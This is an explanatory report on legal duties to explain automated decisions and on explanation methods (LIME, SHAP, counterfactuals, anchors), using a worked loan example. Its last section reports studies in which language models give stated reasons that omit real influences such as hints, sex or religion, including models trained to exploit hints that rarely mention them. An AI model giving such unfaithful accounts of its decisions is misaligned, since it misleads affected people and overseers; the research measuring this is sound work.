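The delay counts against the prediction mainly as evidence that design rules are hard to apply. Lawmakers agreed in 2024 that deployers must be able to interpret high-risk systems, but two years later the standards for demonstrating this were still unfinished. The EU kept the requirement, however, and AKOS lists no weakening of Articles 12 to 14 among the main changes.

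American rules have moved further away from the prediction. Colorado's 2024 law would have required deployers to state the principal reasons for an adverse decision, but its 2026 replacement requires a description of the software's role. The federal consumer finance regulator has also withdrawn its circulars on complex credit models.

### Canada's directive

Canada's federal government has had a binding policy on its own automated decisions since 2019. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers software that makes or assists administrative decisions. Departments must rate each system from level I to IV by its likely impact. Under the April 2023 version, a department using a level I system had to publish a general explanation of common results. At higher levels, the department had to give a meaningful explanation to anyone it denied a benefit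 or service. At levels III and IV, a human had to make the final decision.

In its *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*, the Canadian government criticised the directive for not making clear what counts as a "meaningful explanation". Its later draft, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), was more specific and proposed that departments tell people the principal factors behind an output, "such as a description of the decision tree, scoring or weights", and how officials used the output. The government amended the directive in June 2025, and its *Progress on AI in government* lists greater transparency and stronger testing among the aims of the changes.

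Neither the 2023 version nor the 2024 draft mentions an explanation module. The draft's examples suit models that people can read, since a decision tree or a list of weights is already an explanation. The policy does not bind private companies, and according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, it also excludes the Canada Revenue Agency, so it does not cover many tax decisions.

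The UK has guidance that is closer to a design rule. *Explaining decisions made with AI*, issued by the data protection regulator and the Alan Turing Institute under Project explAIn, tells organisations to build systems from which they can extract the information needed for several types of explanation. But this is advice on how to meet existing duties, which organisations can also meet in other ways.

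### Financial supervisors

Financial supervisors have come closest to proposing a compulsory explanation component. They mainly worry that a bank or insurer will rely on a model that nobody in the firm understands. An insurer might then fail to notice, for example, that its model underprices certain risks.

*Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025) reviewed guidance from Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, the UK and the US. They wrote it for the Financial Stability Institute, part of the Bank for International Settlements, but the views are their own. Most of the guidance did not mention explainability, but it required senior managers to understand their models and independent staff to test them. A firm would struggle to do either with a model it could not explain.

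The International Association of Insurance Supervisors went further in July 2025 with a paper that, as summarized by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, suggests that deploying complex AI "could be conditional on the accompanying deployment of explainability tools". The paper names Shapley values and LIME, two methods of feature attribution. This nearly matches the prediction, but the paper offers it as one option among several. An insurer could instead use only simpler models, or use complex ones only to check the results of traditional ones. The association advises insurers to consider a simpler model where the risks are high or the explanation tools have limitations.

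Pérez-Cruz and colleagues have similar reservations. They warn that explanation techniques can be inaccurate or unstable, and that a firm may need several at once. For critical activities, they suggest that supervisors could require either an inherently explainable model or sufficiently informative explanation techniques. They would let supervisors waive part of this requirement for a model that performs significantly better than simpler ones, if the firm adds safeguards such as frequent testing and human oversight.

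Such a waiver makes sense for a supervisor who wants banks to stay solvent, because a more accurate model should reduce losses overall. It helps the refused applicant much less, because she needs to know whether the model was wrong about her.

### The deployer owes the explanation, but the provider has the evidence

Deployers often buy their models from other companies and know little about how the models work. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority in which half the respondents said they only partly understood the AI they used, because it came from third parties. The SCHUFA ruling addressed the same problem in credit scoring by making the agency answerable for its score.

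With newer systems, the evidence may be spread across more than two companies. *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, a November 2026 analysis by Piernot and Ana Jankov, describes chains of models, data sources and business rules controlled by different organisations. Deployers often log what they send to an AI service and what comes back, but not the model version, prompt or thresholds that shaped the result. The provider may since have updated the model.

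An explanation module does not solve this problem and can even hide it. Suppose the lender refused the loan applicant in the spring, when her late payments took 16 points off her score and left her with 50. The provider then changed the deduction for each late payment from 8 points to 6. When she asks for her reasons in the autumn, a module attached to the current model reports that her late payments took off 12 points and that she scored 54. Both scores lead to a refusal, so nothing alerts the lender that the explanation, though accurate for the current model, does not describe the one that refused her.

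Regulators have dealt with the gap in different ways. The Emirati guidance requires a bank to treat a third-party model as unfit for purpose if the bank does not fully understand it. The American and Japanese guidance that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed let firms adapt their testing to the information they could get. Canada's 2023 directive required departments that bought software to obtain every released version of its proprietary components. The government also had to keep the right to test those components and to let outsiders audit them. An investigator may then be able to rerun a decision if the department has also kept the applicant's data and the system's settings.

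The AI Act relies more on the provider's instructions under Article 13. A deployer can learn from them how the system generally works, but the provider writes them before anyone applies, so they cannot explain the decision about a particular applicant.

### The double-standard objection

Some critics doubt that regulators should demand more explanation from software than from the people it replaces. In *AI Explainability Explained* (2025), the law firm Debevoise argues that human decision-making is also largely unknowable. The firm objects to using opacity as a reason to keep generative AI out of decisions about jobs, loans or college admission. It thinks that for most such decisions, AI can already match the level of explanation people expect from humans.

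The comparison supports a duty to give reasons more than a compulsory explanation component, since a loan officer must also give reasons but no law requires her to record her thoughts. It also shows why equal treatment may require extra work on the software. People often misreport why they decided something, as Doshi-Velez and colleagues note, whereas a developer can make a system store its inputs and steps exactly. If storing them is cheap, there is little reason to excuse a deployer from doing so merely because a loan officer couldn't.

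Cost is a stronger objection to requiring explanation modules everywhere. Doshi-Velez and colleagues worried that the engineering work would burden small companies and push others towards models that are easy to explain but make more mistakes. They saw no point in requiring explanations for a toaster's decisions, but would accept a slightly less accurate loan system if people could check it for discrimination. They also acknowledged in 2017 that there was little data on what explanations would cost.

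### How far the prediction has come true

The prediction has come true for duties to give reasons, which now extend well beyond credit. It has partly come true for interpretable design, which the EU has made compulsory but will not enforce for Annex III systems until December 2027. It has not come true for explanation modules, which regulators have so far only suggested.

Many firms use explanation modules anyway, for reasons such as satisfying a supervisor or finding faults in a model. In the British survey, the explanation techniques that financial firms used most were feature importance and SHAP, a method based on Shapley values. A European standard or a national rule on insurance could still make such modules mandatory. Whether that would help affected people depends partly on whether the modules describe the models accurately.

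## How do explanation modules work, and do they describe the model accurately?

Many explanation modules send altered versions of an application through the decision model, record the resulting scores, and fit a simple pattern to them. Four well-known methods do this in different ways to answer different questions. The table applies them to the loan applicant from the first section. She has an income of 36,000, two late payments and debts of 20,000, and she scored 50 when she needed 60.

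| Method | Question | Answer in the loan case |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | How would small changes to each input move the score? | Up 1 point per extra thousand of income, down 8 per late payment, down 0.5 per thousand of debt |
| SHAP | Which inputs account for the gap between her score and a reference group's? | Compared with the average applicant, late payments cost her 12 points, debt 5 and income 4 |
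| Counterfactual search | What is the smallest change that would have got her the loan? | An income of 46,000 |
| Anchors | Which facts were enough for a refusal, almost whatever the others were? | Two or more late payments and an income of 36,000 or less |

### LIME: a simple model of the neighbourhood

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, comes from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin's *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). A complex model may be impossible to summarise as a whole, but close to one person's application it may behave almost like a weighted sum. LIME estimates that sum in four steps:

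1. Make many altered copies of the application.
2. Run each copy through the model and record its score.
3. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the real application.
4. Fit a simple formula, usually with only a few inputs, that matches the recorded scores as well as possible, especially for the nearest copies.

In symbols, LIME chooses the simple formula g that minimises

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

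Here f(z) is the model's score for an altered copy z, g(z) is the simple formula's score for it, and π(z) is the weight z gets for its closeness to the original. Ω(g) is a penalty that grows as the formula becomes more complicated.

The loan formula is already a weighted sum, so LIME would recover its true weights. Suppose the lender stops counting after the third late payment. If LIME tests applications with one, two or three late payments, it estimates that each lowers the score by 8 points. If it tests zero to four and weights them equally, the best-fitting line gives a deduction of 6.4 points per late payment, a figure the lender never uses. The explanation therefore depends on how large a neighbourhood the module examines.

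Ribeiro and colleagues recognised that a model can be so non-linear, even near a single case, that no weighted sum describes it faithfully. They suggested measuring how well the weighted sum matches the model's outputs on the altered copies and showing users the result.

### SHAP: dividing up the gap

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. In SHAP, the team members are the inputs, and the winnings are the gap between the applicant's score and the average score of a reference group.

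SHAP starts from the group's average score, as if the lender knew nothing about the applicant. It then reveals her details one at a time, fills in the details it has not yet revealed with values from the group, and credits each change in the score to the detail it has just revealed. Because the order can matter, SHAP averages the results over every possible order. The contribution of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

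The sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, and n is the total number of inputs. The term v(S) is the average score when the lender knows only the inputs in S, so the last bracket is the change in the average score from also learning i. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i.

Averaging matters when inputs interact. Suppose the lender took off 6 extra points from anyone with both a late payment and debts above 15,000, and the reference applicant had neither. In any one order, SHAP attributes the whole penalty to whichever of the two inputs it reveals last. Averaged over all orders, each gets 3 points.

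The original loan formula has no such interactions, so the order makes no difference and each contribution is a single multiplication. In this example, which uses new averages, the average applicant has an income of 40,000, half a late payment and debts of 10,000, and scores 71. The applicant earns 4,000 less than average, which lowers her score by 4 points. She also has 1.5 more late payments, which subtract 8 points each, and 10,000 more debt, which subtracts half a point per thousand. The contributions are −4, −12 and −5, which bring the score from 71 down to 50.

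The lender could also compare her with applicants of her own age, or with other people it has refused:

| Reference group | Average income, late payments and debt | Group's score | Income | Late payments | Debt | Her score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 40, 0.5, 10 | 71 | −4 | −12 | −5 | 50 |
| Applicants of her age | 38, 0, 30 | 63 | −2 | −16 | +5 | 50 |
| Refused applicants | 42, 2, 24 | 54 | −6 | 0 | +2 | 50 |

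Her debt counts against her in the first row and in her favour in the second, because people her age owe more than she does. Both calculations are correct. The first explains why she scored below the average applicant, and the second explains why she scored below people her age. The third row, which compares her with refused applicants, would harm her most if the late payments belong to someone else with the same name. Refused applicants have two late payments on average, the same number as on her record, so the false entries contribute nothing and there would be no reason to mention them in a letter based on this comparison.

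Lundberg and Lee proved that only one way of dividing the gap meets three reasonable conditions, including that the contributions add up exactly to the model's score. This proof is a large part of SHAP's appeal, but it applies only after someone has chosen a comparison group, and it doesn't establish which group to choose.

Recent papers differ on how much the choice of reference data matters in practice. *RelShap* (2026) reports a negligible difference between using the training data and using the full data set, provided the two have similar distributions. That result applies to a developer who draws an ordinary sample, but not to one who uses only people of one age or only people the lender has refused. In *VARSHAP* (2025), researchers trained models on two sets of invented patient data that differed only in how one group of patients behaved. The contribution of one input changed from positive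 to negative for the same patient, even though that patient was far from the group.

Exact calculation can also be slow. A model with 20 inputs has more than a million possible sets S, so many programs examine only a sample of them. When SHAP fills in missing details with other people's values, it can also create unrealistic applicants, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years in the same job, and the explanation then depends partly on how the model scores them.

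### Counterfactual search: the nearest approval

A counterfactual explanation needs no reference group, but it does need a measure of distance. Wachter and colleagues described the search as a minimisation. For a real application x and a required score y′, the program looks for an altered application x′ that makes the following as small as possible:

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term penalises an altered application for missing the required score, and the second measures how far it is from the real one. The program raises λ until the altered application's score is close enough to the required score. To calculate d, Wachter and colleagues proposed dividing the change in each input by how much that input typically varies in the data, then adding the results. This tends to produce explanations in which only one or two inputs change.

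The answer depends on these typical amounts. Suppose late payments typically vary by one and debts by 5,000. If incomes typically vary by 10,000, the nearest approved application has an income of 46,000. If incomes typically vary by only 4,000, a raise of 10,000 counts as a much bigger change, and the nearest approved application has an income of 38,000 and one late payment. Only the second answer would prompt the applicant to check her payment record.

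Wachter and colleagues found a similar effect in a small neural network that predicted law students' grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance test scores. With a crude distance measure, the search produced impossible students, including one with a negative grade average. According to the counterfactuals from the better measure, Black students would have had an average predicted grade if they had been white and had a different test score, which revealed that the predictions depended on race. A counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that the predictions are independent of race, because a smaller change to other inputs may have been enough to produce the same result.

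### Anchors: a rule that holds the decision in place

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, took a different approach and looked for facts that are sufficient for the decision. A rule A is an anchor for an application x if x satisfies it and

P( f(z) = f(x) given that z satisfies A ) ≥ 0.95

At least 95% of the altered applications that satisfy the rule get the same decision as the original. The program starts with an empty rule and adds conditions such as "at least two late payments". It tests each candidate rule on sampled applications and gives priority to rules that cover many cases.

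In the loan case, "two or more late payments and an income of 36,000 or less" is an anchor for refusal. The only exception is someone with an income of exactly 36,000, exactly two late payments and no debt, who would score 60. The rule shows the applicant which two facts to check first.

In a study with 26 students who knew some machine learning, participants saw explanations and then predicted what the model would do with new cases. In one task, the model estimated whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. After seeing one anchor, which is a rule, participants were right every time they made a prediction, compared with 68% of the time after one LIME explanation. They made predictions for 43% of cases with the anchor and 89% with LIME, because they could see when the anchor's rule didn't apply but tended to apply the LIME explanation too widely.

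Anchors work badly near the threshold, where almost any change would reverse the decision. The model gave one man a 57% chance of earning more than $50,000, and the rule explaining that prediction needed nine conditions, including his race, sex, age band and marital status. An applicant who narrowly misses a loan may get a similar list, even though correcting a small error in her record could change the result.

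### Do the explanations stay the same?

An explanation that changes when nothing relevant has changed cannot be a reliable description of the model. LIME's explanations can change in this way because it chooses its altered copies at random. Ribeiro and colleagues thought the method was fairly robust to this randomness, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identified it as a source of uncertainty that users should not ignore. *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026) supports the later view. It scored the stability of explanations on business data and found LIME consistently noisier than SHAP. Stability also varied with the type of model. On German Credit, a widely used set of 1,000 loan applications, LIME explanations scored 0.79 for one tree-based model and 0.64 for another, where higher scores mean greater stability.

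*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) lists three sources of variation in SHAP's explanations: which sets of inputs the program samples, which reference data it uses, and randomness in the model's training. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) compared how SHAP ranked the inputs across a range of models trained on Taiwanese credit card data. The strongest and weakest predictors kept stable ranks, while the ranks of others varied widely. The paper advises lenders to give unstable inputs extra scrutiny before using them in explanations for customers.

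Some of the movement in the Taiwanese result may reflect real differences between the models, since a faithful explanation ought to change when the model changes. The movement still matters to a refused applicant, because a factor listed in her letter as a principal reason might have ranked far lower if the lender had retrained its model.

An explanation can also change with how the module represents the inputs. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) gives the example of a 30-year-old borrower whose age seems less important when the explanation uses broad age bands instead of exact ages, even though the model and its decision are the same. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) compared thousands of SHAP and LIME explanations and found that grouping numbers into bands shifted LIME's attributions but barely changed its measure of fit.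 This undermines the safeguard proposed in 2016, because a user who checked only the fit would not notice that the explanation had changed.

Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, argues that approximating a complex function with a simpler one is inherently unstable, and that better methods can't fix this. That seems too sweeping, because taking more samples reduces the random part of the instability, and calculating SHAP values exactly, which is possible for some kinds of model, removes it. But more computation can't settle which reference group or distance measure to use.

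### When methods disagree

Data scientists often run several explanation methods on the same decision, so they see how the results differ. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies, and 21 had often seen methods disagree. One had seen a loan refusal where one method showed a bankruptcy counting towards refusal and another showed it counting towards approval.

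Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on four data sets. They measured how often two methods picked the same top inputs, ranked them in the same order and agreed on whether each one raised or lowered the model's output. For a neural network trained on criminal defendants' records, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in partly opposite orders for several defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on the German Credit data set, which has 20 inputs instead of seven, and stronger still on news articles. But LIME and SHAP agreed closely on photographs, where they scored whole patches of the image.

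In a separate survey, Krishna and colleagues asked people who used these methods how they handled disagreements between explanations at work. Of the 14 who had encountered any, seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no clear way to decide, and two suggested measuring faithfulness. The paper reports that 86% used arbitrary rules or didn't know what to do, but that is 12 people, too few to establish how the profession behaves. A related exercise was more revealing. When participants had to choose between two conflicting explanations, about a third of the reasons they gave were that one matched their intuition better. In those cases they were choosing the more plausible explanation, which may not be the more faithful one.

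The 2022 results were about older models and methods, but *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, a credit study from August 2026, found much the same. Across the data set as a whole, SHAP and LIME shared eight of their ten most important inputs. With only 17 inputs, two random lists of ten would share about six. Their rankings matched poorly, and LIME's most important input, home ownership, came eleventh under SHAP. A lender that lists four principal reasons could therefore send quite different letters depending on which method it used.

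LIME and SHAP can disagree and both be right, because they measure different things. In the loan case, LIME gives income a positive weight because earning more would raise the score, while SHAP gives it −4 because the applicant earns less than average. LIME also ranks income above debt, since a thousand of income moves the score more than a thousand of debt, but SHAP ranks debt above income when it compares her with all applicants. Anyone who has the formula can confirm that both are right. This is harder to check with an opaque model, where a disagreement might arise because the methods measure different things, or from sampling noise or a poor approximation.

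*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposed training models so that explanation methods agree more often. This would spare data scientists some confusion, but agreement is weak evidence of accuracy because two methods can make the same mistake.

### Explanations from an interested party

In most disputes, the deployer or its supplier chooses the explanation method, its settings and the reference group. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) argues that this makes post-hoc explanations unsuitable for contesting decisions. The paper distinguishes cooperative settings, such as a developer looking for faults in their own model, from adversarial ones, such as a dispute between a bank and an applicant it has refused. The bank expects the applicant to use the explanation against it, so it has a reason to choose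 one that gives her little help in challenging the refusal.

Their argument depends on how many defensible explanations the bank can choose from. Using a common type of model on the German Credit data, they found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person. They also compared two models trained on the same diabetes data. The models agreed on 94% of predictions, yet SHAP could explain the same prediction quite differently for each model. A bank can therefore influence its explanations before anyone applies for a loan by choosing among several equally accurate models.

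Bordt and colleagues also deny that a complicated model has a single true reason for its decision that an expert could uncover to settle the matter. An examiner can reject a method that ignores the model, or an explanation that contradicts the model's outputs. But if several explanations pass these checks, the examiner has no grounds for singling one out as correct. The bank can then choose a convenient explanation without saying anything false.

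Besides the danger of selective emphasis, a deployer can make explanations hide a bias, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) report in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a survey of more than 300 publications. They conclude that post-hoc explanations cannot certify that a model treats groups fairly.

Bordt and colleagues show that deployers have the opportunity and the incentive to choose explanations that suit them, but do not document how often this happens. Many lenders may use the default settings of a popular program. Those lenders would not be choosing explanations to suit themselves, but a default reference group can conceal a false entry just as well as a chosen one.

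The law could limit the deployer's discretion. A regulator might prescribe the method and the reference group, or require the deployer to disclose them so that the applicant knows whom she was compared with. American credit rules limit the choice only partly, since the official commentary accepts comparisons with two different groups. European data protection law requires a faithful account, but that doesn't determine which row of the SHAP table to use, since all three describe the same formula correctly. With an interpretable model, the lender could show the applicant the sum itself.

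Some of these concerns are shared by legal experts. *The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025) reports nine questionnaires and six interviews in which legal experts responded to several types of explanation of a credit decision. They found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information, and discussed how the organisation's interests might differ from the applicant's. The group was small, but its members had far more legal training than most people who are refused credit.

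### What the methods do well

Defenders of these methods can point to a good record of finding faults. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a program that sorted online posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism. It was right 94% of the time on test data. Using LIME, they found that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which came from the message headers and had nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. Developers could not have seen from the accuracy score that the program would fail on posts from elsewhere.

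Explanations can also expose unfairness when the person running them wants to find it. Ribeiro and colleagues generated rules to explain a model that predicted reoffending. The rules repeatedly included race and sex, and the researchers concluded that the model would be unfair if courts used it for bail decisions. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) analysed SHAP values over many cases to check whether a model treated groups differently, and got more stable results than with LIME. Random errors in single explanations tend to cancel out over thousands of cases, but a badly chosen reference group would distort all the explanations in the same way.

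An outside auditor may not need explanations to uncover systematic bias. Wachter and colleagues, who favour explanations for individuals, thought that large-scale statistical analysis was probably the best way to find it. Bordt and colleagues go further and argue that an examiner who can run the model should test its decisions directly and ignore the deployer's explanations. They accept that explanations are useful for debugging and scientific discovery, where everyone involved wants to find the fault.

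A developer can also test what an explanation suggests. If LIME highlights the word "Posting", she can delete the word, run the program again and see whether the answer changes. A surprising explanation is useful to her even if it turns out to be wrong, since checking it takes only a few minutes. The loan applicant, by contrast, has only the letter. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that even if something in it looks odd, this shows at most that the model makes a mistake somewhere near her case.

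## Do language models state the real reasons for their decisions?

A lender that uses a language model to decide on loan applications can have the same model write the refusal letters. Such a letter may read better than the output of an explanation module, and it can include details that don't fit into a table of features, such as a gap in someone's employment history. But the reasons in the letter may not be the ones that led to the refusal.

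*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways in which a self-report can be unfaithful. It is incomplete if it omits a factor that influenced the answer, and unsound if it cites a factor that did not. If a language model refuses the loan applicant because of her informal writing style, but the letter cites her debts, which made no difference, the letter is both incomplete and unsound. She might then pay off her debts, apply again in the same style, and be refused for the same reason.

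### Why a self-report need not be faithful

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting what comes next in a text. If someone asks the model for its reasons after the decision, it continues a text that already contains the application and the refusal. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plausible to Actionable* that the model has no access to information about how it reached the decision, and that its reasons are therefore unlikely to come from introspection.

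A chain of thought comes before the answer, so it can at least affect the answer. But the model can still draw on the whole application, and a detail can influence the result without appearing in the reasoning. Asking for reasons may also change the decision, since Herrewijnen and colleagues cite evidence that it affects models' accuracy. A lender therefore can't safely have the model decide without giving reasons and then rerun it for the few applicants who ask for them, because the second run might explain a different decision.

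Training can also make a language model less likely to state its real reasons. Developers often train language models to produce responses that score well with a reward model, a program that rates responses in place of a human judge. *Truthful or Fabricated?* (2025) points out that the reward model receives only the text, so it cannot detect whether the stated reasons produced the answer. If it penalizes the use of an applicant's sex, a response that relies on her sex without mentioning it will score higher than one that mentions it, and training will make such omissions more common even if nobody intended this.

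These arguments don't show how often self-reports are wrong. To find out, researchers change something in the input and compare the model's behaviour with its stated reasons.

### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Miles Turpin and co-authors published one of the first studies of this question in 2023. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they added misleading cues to reasoning questions, such as a suggested answer from a supposed expert. The cues swayed the models' answers, but the models did not mention them in their chains of thought. In another task, the models had to choose between two people from different social groups on very weak evidence. They could cite this evidence to rationalise a choice that actually depended on a social bias. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) later reused this task in *Walk the Talk?*.

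For *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic ran a similar test on reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering. Researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at the cases where a hint changed the answer. As Young reports, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. When training made a model exploit hints more often to earn rewards, the model mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

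Young extended the test to 12 models with published weights. Each model answered 498 questions, first without a hint and then with each of six kinds of hint. These included a professor's opinion, an answer the model had supposedly given earlier, and a claim that someone had obtained the answer key without permission. In 10,276 cases, the model switched to the wrong answer that the hint suggested. On average, the chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, with rates ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

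These percentages depend heavily on how researchers set up the test, and also on how they judge the reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study, almost twice Anthropic's figure, probably in part because Young's hints were more explicit. Young used another language model to decide whether a chain of thought really acknowledged the hint, and it judged that 53.9% did in the cases involving a professor's opinion. A second procedure, which began with a keyword search, put the figure at 97.3% for the same cases.

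Young also compared the chains of thought with the final answers, using a rougher keyword count. About 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, but only about 28.6% of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. The gap may be partly because the prompt asked the models to select one option, which gave them little reason to write a full explanation. Still, a lender that sends applicants only the final answer may be withholding a more faithful account in the chain of thought.

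### Factors missing from hiring and loan decisions

Real applications usually include facts that should not affect the decision. Matton and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, an older model, to choose between two candidates for a nursing job. Candidate A was a 54-year-old man and Candidate B a 26-year-old woman, each with a short list of good qualities. Across 100 trials, the model chose B 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped only the candidates' sexes, it chose B 30% of the time. The model's explanations cited age, skills and personality, but never sex.

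To measure this more generally, Matton and colleagues calculate two numbers for each factor in a question. One is its causal effect, which measures how far the model's answers shift when the factor changes. The other is the share of explanations that cite the factor as an influence. The faithfulness score for a question is the correlation between the two:

Faithfulness = corr(causal effects, citation rates)

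A score near 1 means that the explanations cite the influential factors often and the others rarely. A score below zero means that they tend to cite the wrong ones. One exam question described a young woman who had collapsed at cheerleading practice and was refusing food and fluids, and asked how to treat her in the long term. For three of the factors, Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced these results:

| Factor | Causal effect | Share of explanations citing it |
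|---|---|---|
| Her mental state on arrival | 0.32 | 0% |
| Her refusal of further treatment | 0.10 | 96% |
| Her vital signs on arrival | 0.07 | 100% |

A doctor who read the explanations would have learned nothing about the most influential factor. The score for this question was −0.27, though the uncertainty range included small positive values. Across 30 medical questions, the three models the researchers tested scored between 0.30 and 0.50, so their explanations partly reflected the real influences.

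In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for factors that models leave out of their explanations, using decisions closer to those that people contest. They had seven models screen job applicants, approve loans and admit students. A separate language model read a few applications and suggested factors that might matter, then produced two versions of each application that differed in one factor. The researchers counted a factor as an unstated bias if it shifted approvals in one direction by more than chance would explain and the models cited it in at most 30% of the cases where the decision changed between versions.

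All seven models had at least one such bias. Most of these biases favoured women or applicants from ethnic minorities. Some models also favoured loan applicants who wrote formally or appeared proficient in English. The effects were small, between 1.5 and 6 percentage points.

Claude Sonnet 4 refused one loan application and approved another that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Neither explanation mentioned religion. Both discussed the same debt-to-income ratio, but the model called it an insurmountable concern when it refused the loan and said the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed it when it approved. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and its reasoning cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed.

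The refused applicant would have trouble contesting this decision. The letter would state her debt-to-income ratio correctly, so she would find no error in the figures. She would not learn from the letter that the model had accepted the same ratio in an otherwise identical application.

The edits may have changed more than the intended factor, and Arcuschin and colleagues warn that this could affect the apparent direction of a bias. About a third of the individual effects had confidence intervals that included zero. The general pattern is better supported because it recurred across models from different companies and all three kinds of decision.

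A model that mentions a sensitive factor can still be influenced by it. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one race-related factor in 67.5% of its explanations, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. In loan cases, Grok sometimes added that such details were irrelevant. Arcuschin and colleagues counted these denials as mentions, so Grok had few unstated biases by their definition. An applicant who reads that her ethnicity was irrelevant cannot check whether this is true.

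### Changing the reason the model gave

Researchers can also change the fact cited in the stated reason and see whether the decision changes. Many applicants do something similar when they appeal. For example, if they were told they were rejected because of a missing document, they send the document.

Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tested this with quiz questions, where the "candidates" were possible answers, not job applicants. One question asked which of two films had the director who died later. The model chose from six films with short profiles and said it had ruled out *The Hole in the Wall* because the profile did not mention the director's death. Rastogi then added a sentence to that profile saying the director had died in 2010. The sentence came from another film's profile, with the film's name changed, and was not true of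 *The Hole in the Wall*, but the model switched its answer to *The Hole in the Wall*. Adding an irrelevant sentence of similar length made no difference.

For the main result, Rastogi put about 380 such questions to three small open models. In 25 cases, the model switched to the rejected option after receiving the missing fact but not after receiving the irrelevant sentence. The reverse happened in 7 cases. The difference was statistically significant, with an odds ratio of 3.57 (25/7). The stated reason therefore seems to have had some connection with the choice, though three other small models showed no significant effect.

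Rastogi designed the study mainly to test whether adding the missing fact to another option that lacked it would also make the model more likely to choose that option, as it should if the fact really affects the model's choice. The results leaned this way, with an odds ratio of 2.83, but the effect was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.2428). In the strongest result, which came from trials with six options, adding an irrelevant sentence to an option made the model switch to it more often if the model had named that option than if it had not. Some of the switches may therefore have happened because an edit drew attention to the runner-up, whatever the edit contained.

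Supplying the missing fact also changed few choices overall. This doesn't prove that the stated reasons were false, because an option can still be worse than its rival with that fact added. A job applicant could likewise send in a missing certificate and still lose to someone with more experience.

About 32% of the specific complaints in Rastogi's study were wrong because the profile contained the fact the model called missing. Screening systems can also make the opposite mistake and overlook a missing qualification. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, removed required qualifications from CVs and asked four models to label each qualification as present, absent or unclear. The models detected between 26% and 87% of the removals. Roy and colleagues stress that comparing a model's stated reasons with the CV does not establish whether those reasons produced the decision. But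 an applicant can make this comparison without access to the model, and can easily disprove "no evidence of SQL experience" if the CV describes three years of it.

A model can also give a counterfactual explanation by stating which change would have reversed its decision. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) had models edit the input to change their answer, then checked whether the answer changed. Larger models did this more reliably. A successful edit shows that the change was enough to reverse the decision, but other changes might have worked too, as with counterfactuals from an explanation module.

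Other tests examine how much weight a model assigns to each part of the input. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) describes a question that DeepSeek-V4-Flash declined to answer because the text did not provide the information. The model attributed its refusal entirely to one paragraph, but removing any of the paragraphs changed the response. In another case, a model's report left out the person's sex, which had affected the answer, and exaggerated the influence of factors that had not affected it. The paper treats the first case as a mistake and the second as suppression. Someone who receives only the report would find it hard to tell the two apart.

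### Explanations that help predict other decisions

The evidence so far concerns particular failures. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) instead measures how much useful information models' self-reports contain. Its premise is that a faithful explanation should reveal a model's criteria and so help an observer predict the model's answers to similar cases.

The researchers tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of cases. The tasks included predicting heart disease, income and whether an employee would leave a company. The two cases in a pair usually differed in one or two details. Five other language models, acting as observers, saw the first case and the tested model's answer, then predicted its answer to the second case, once without the tested model's explanation and once with it.

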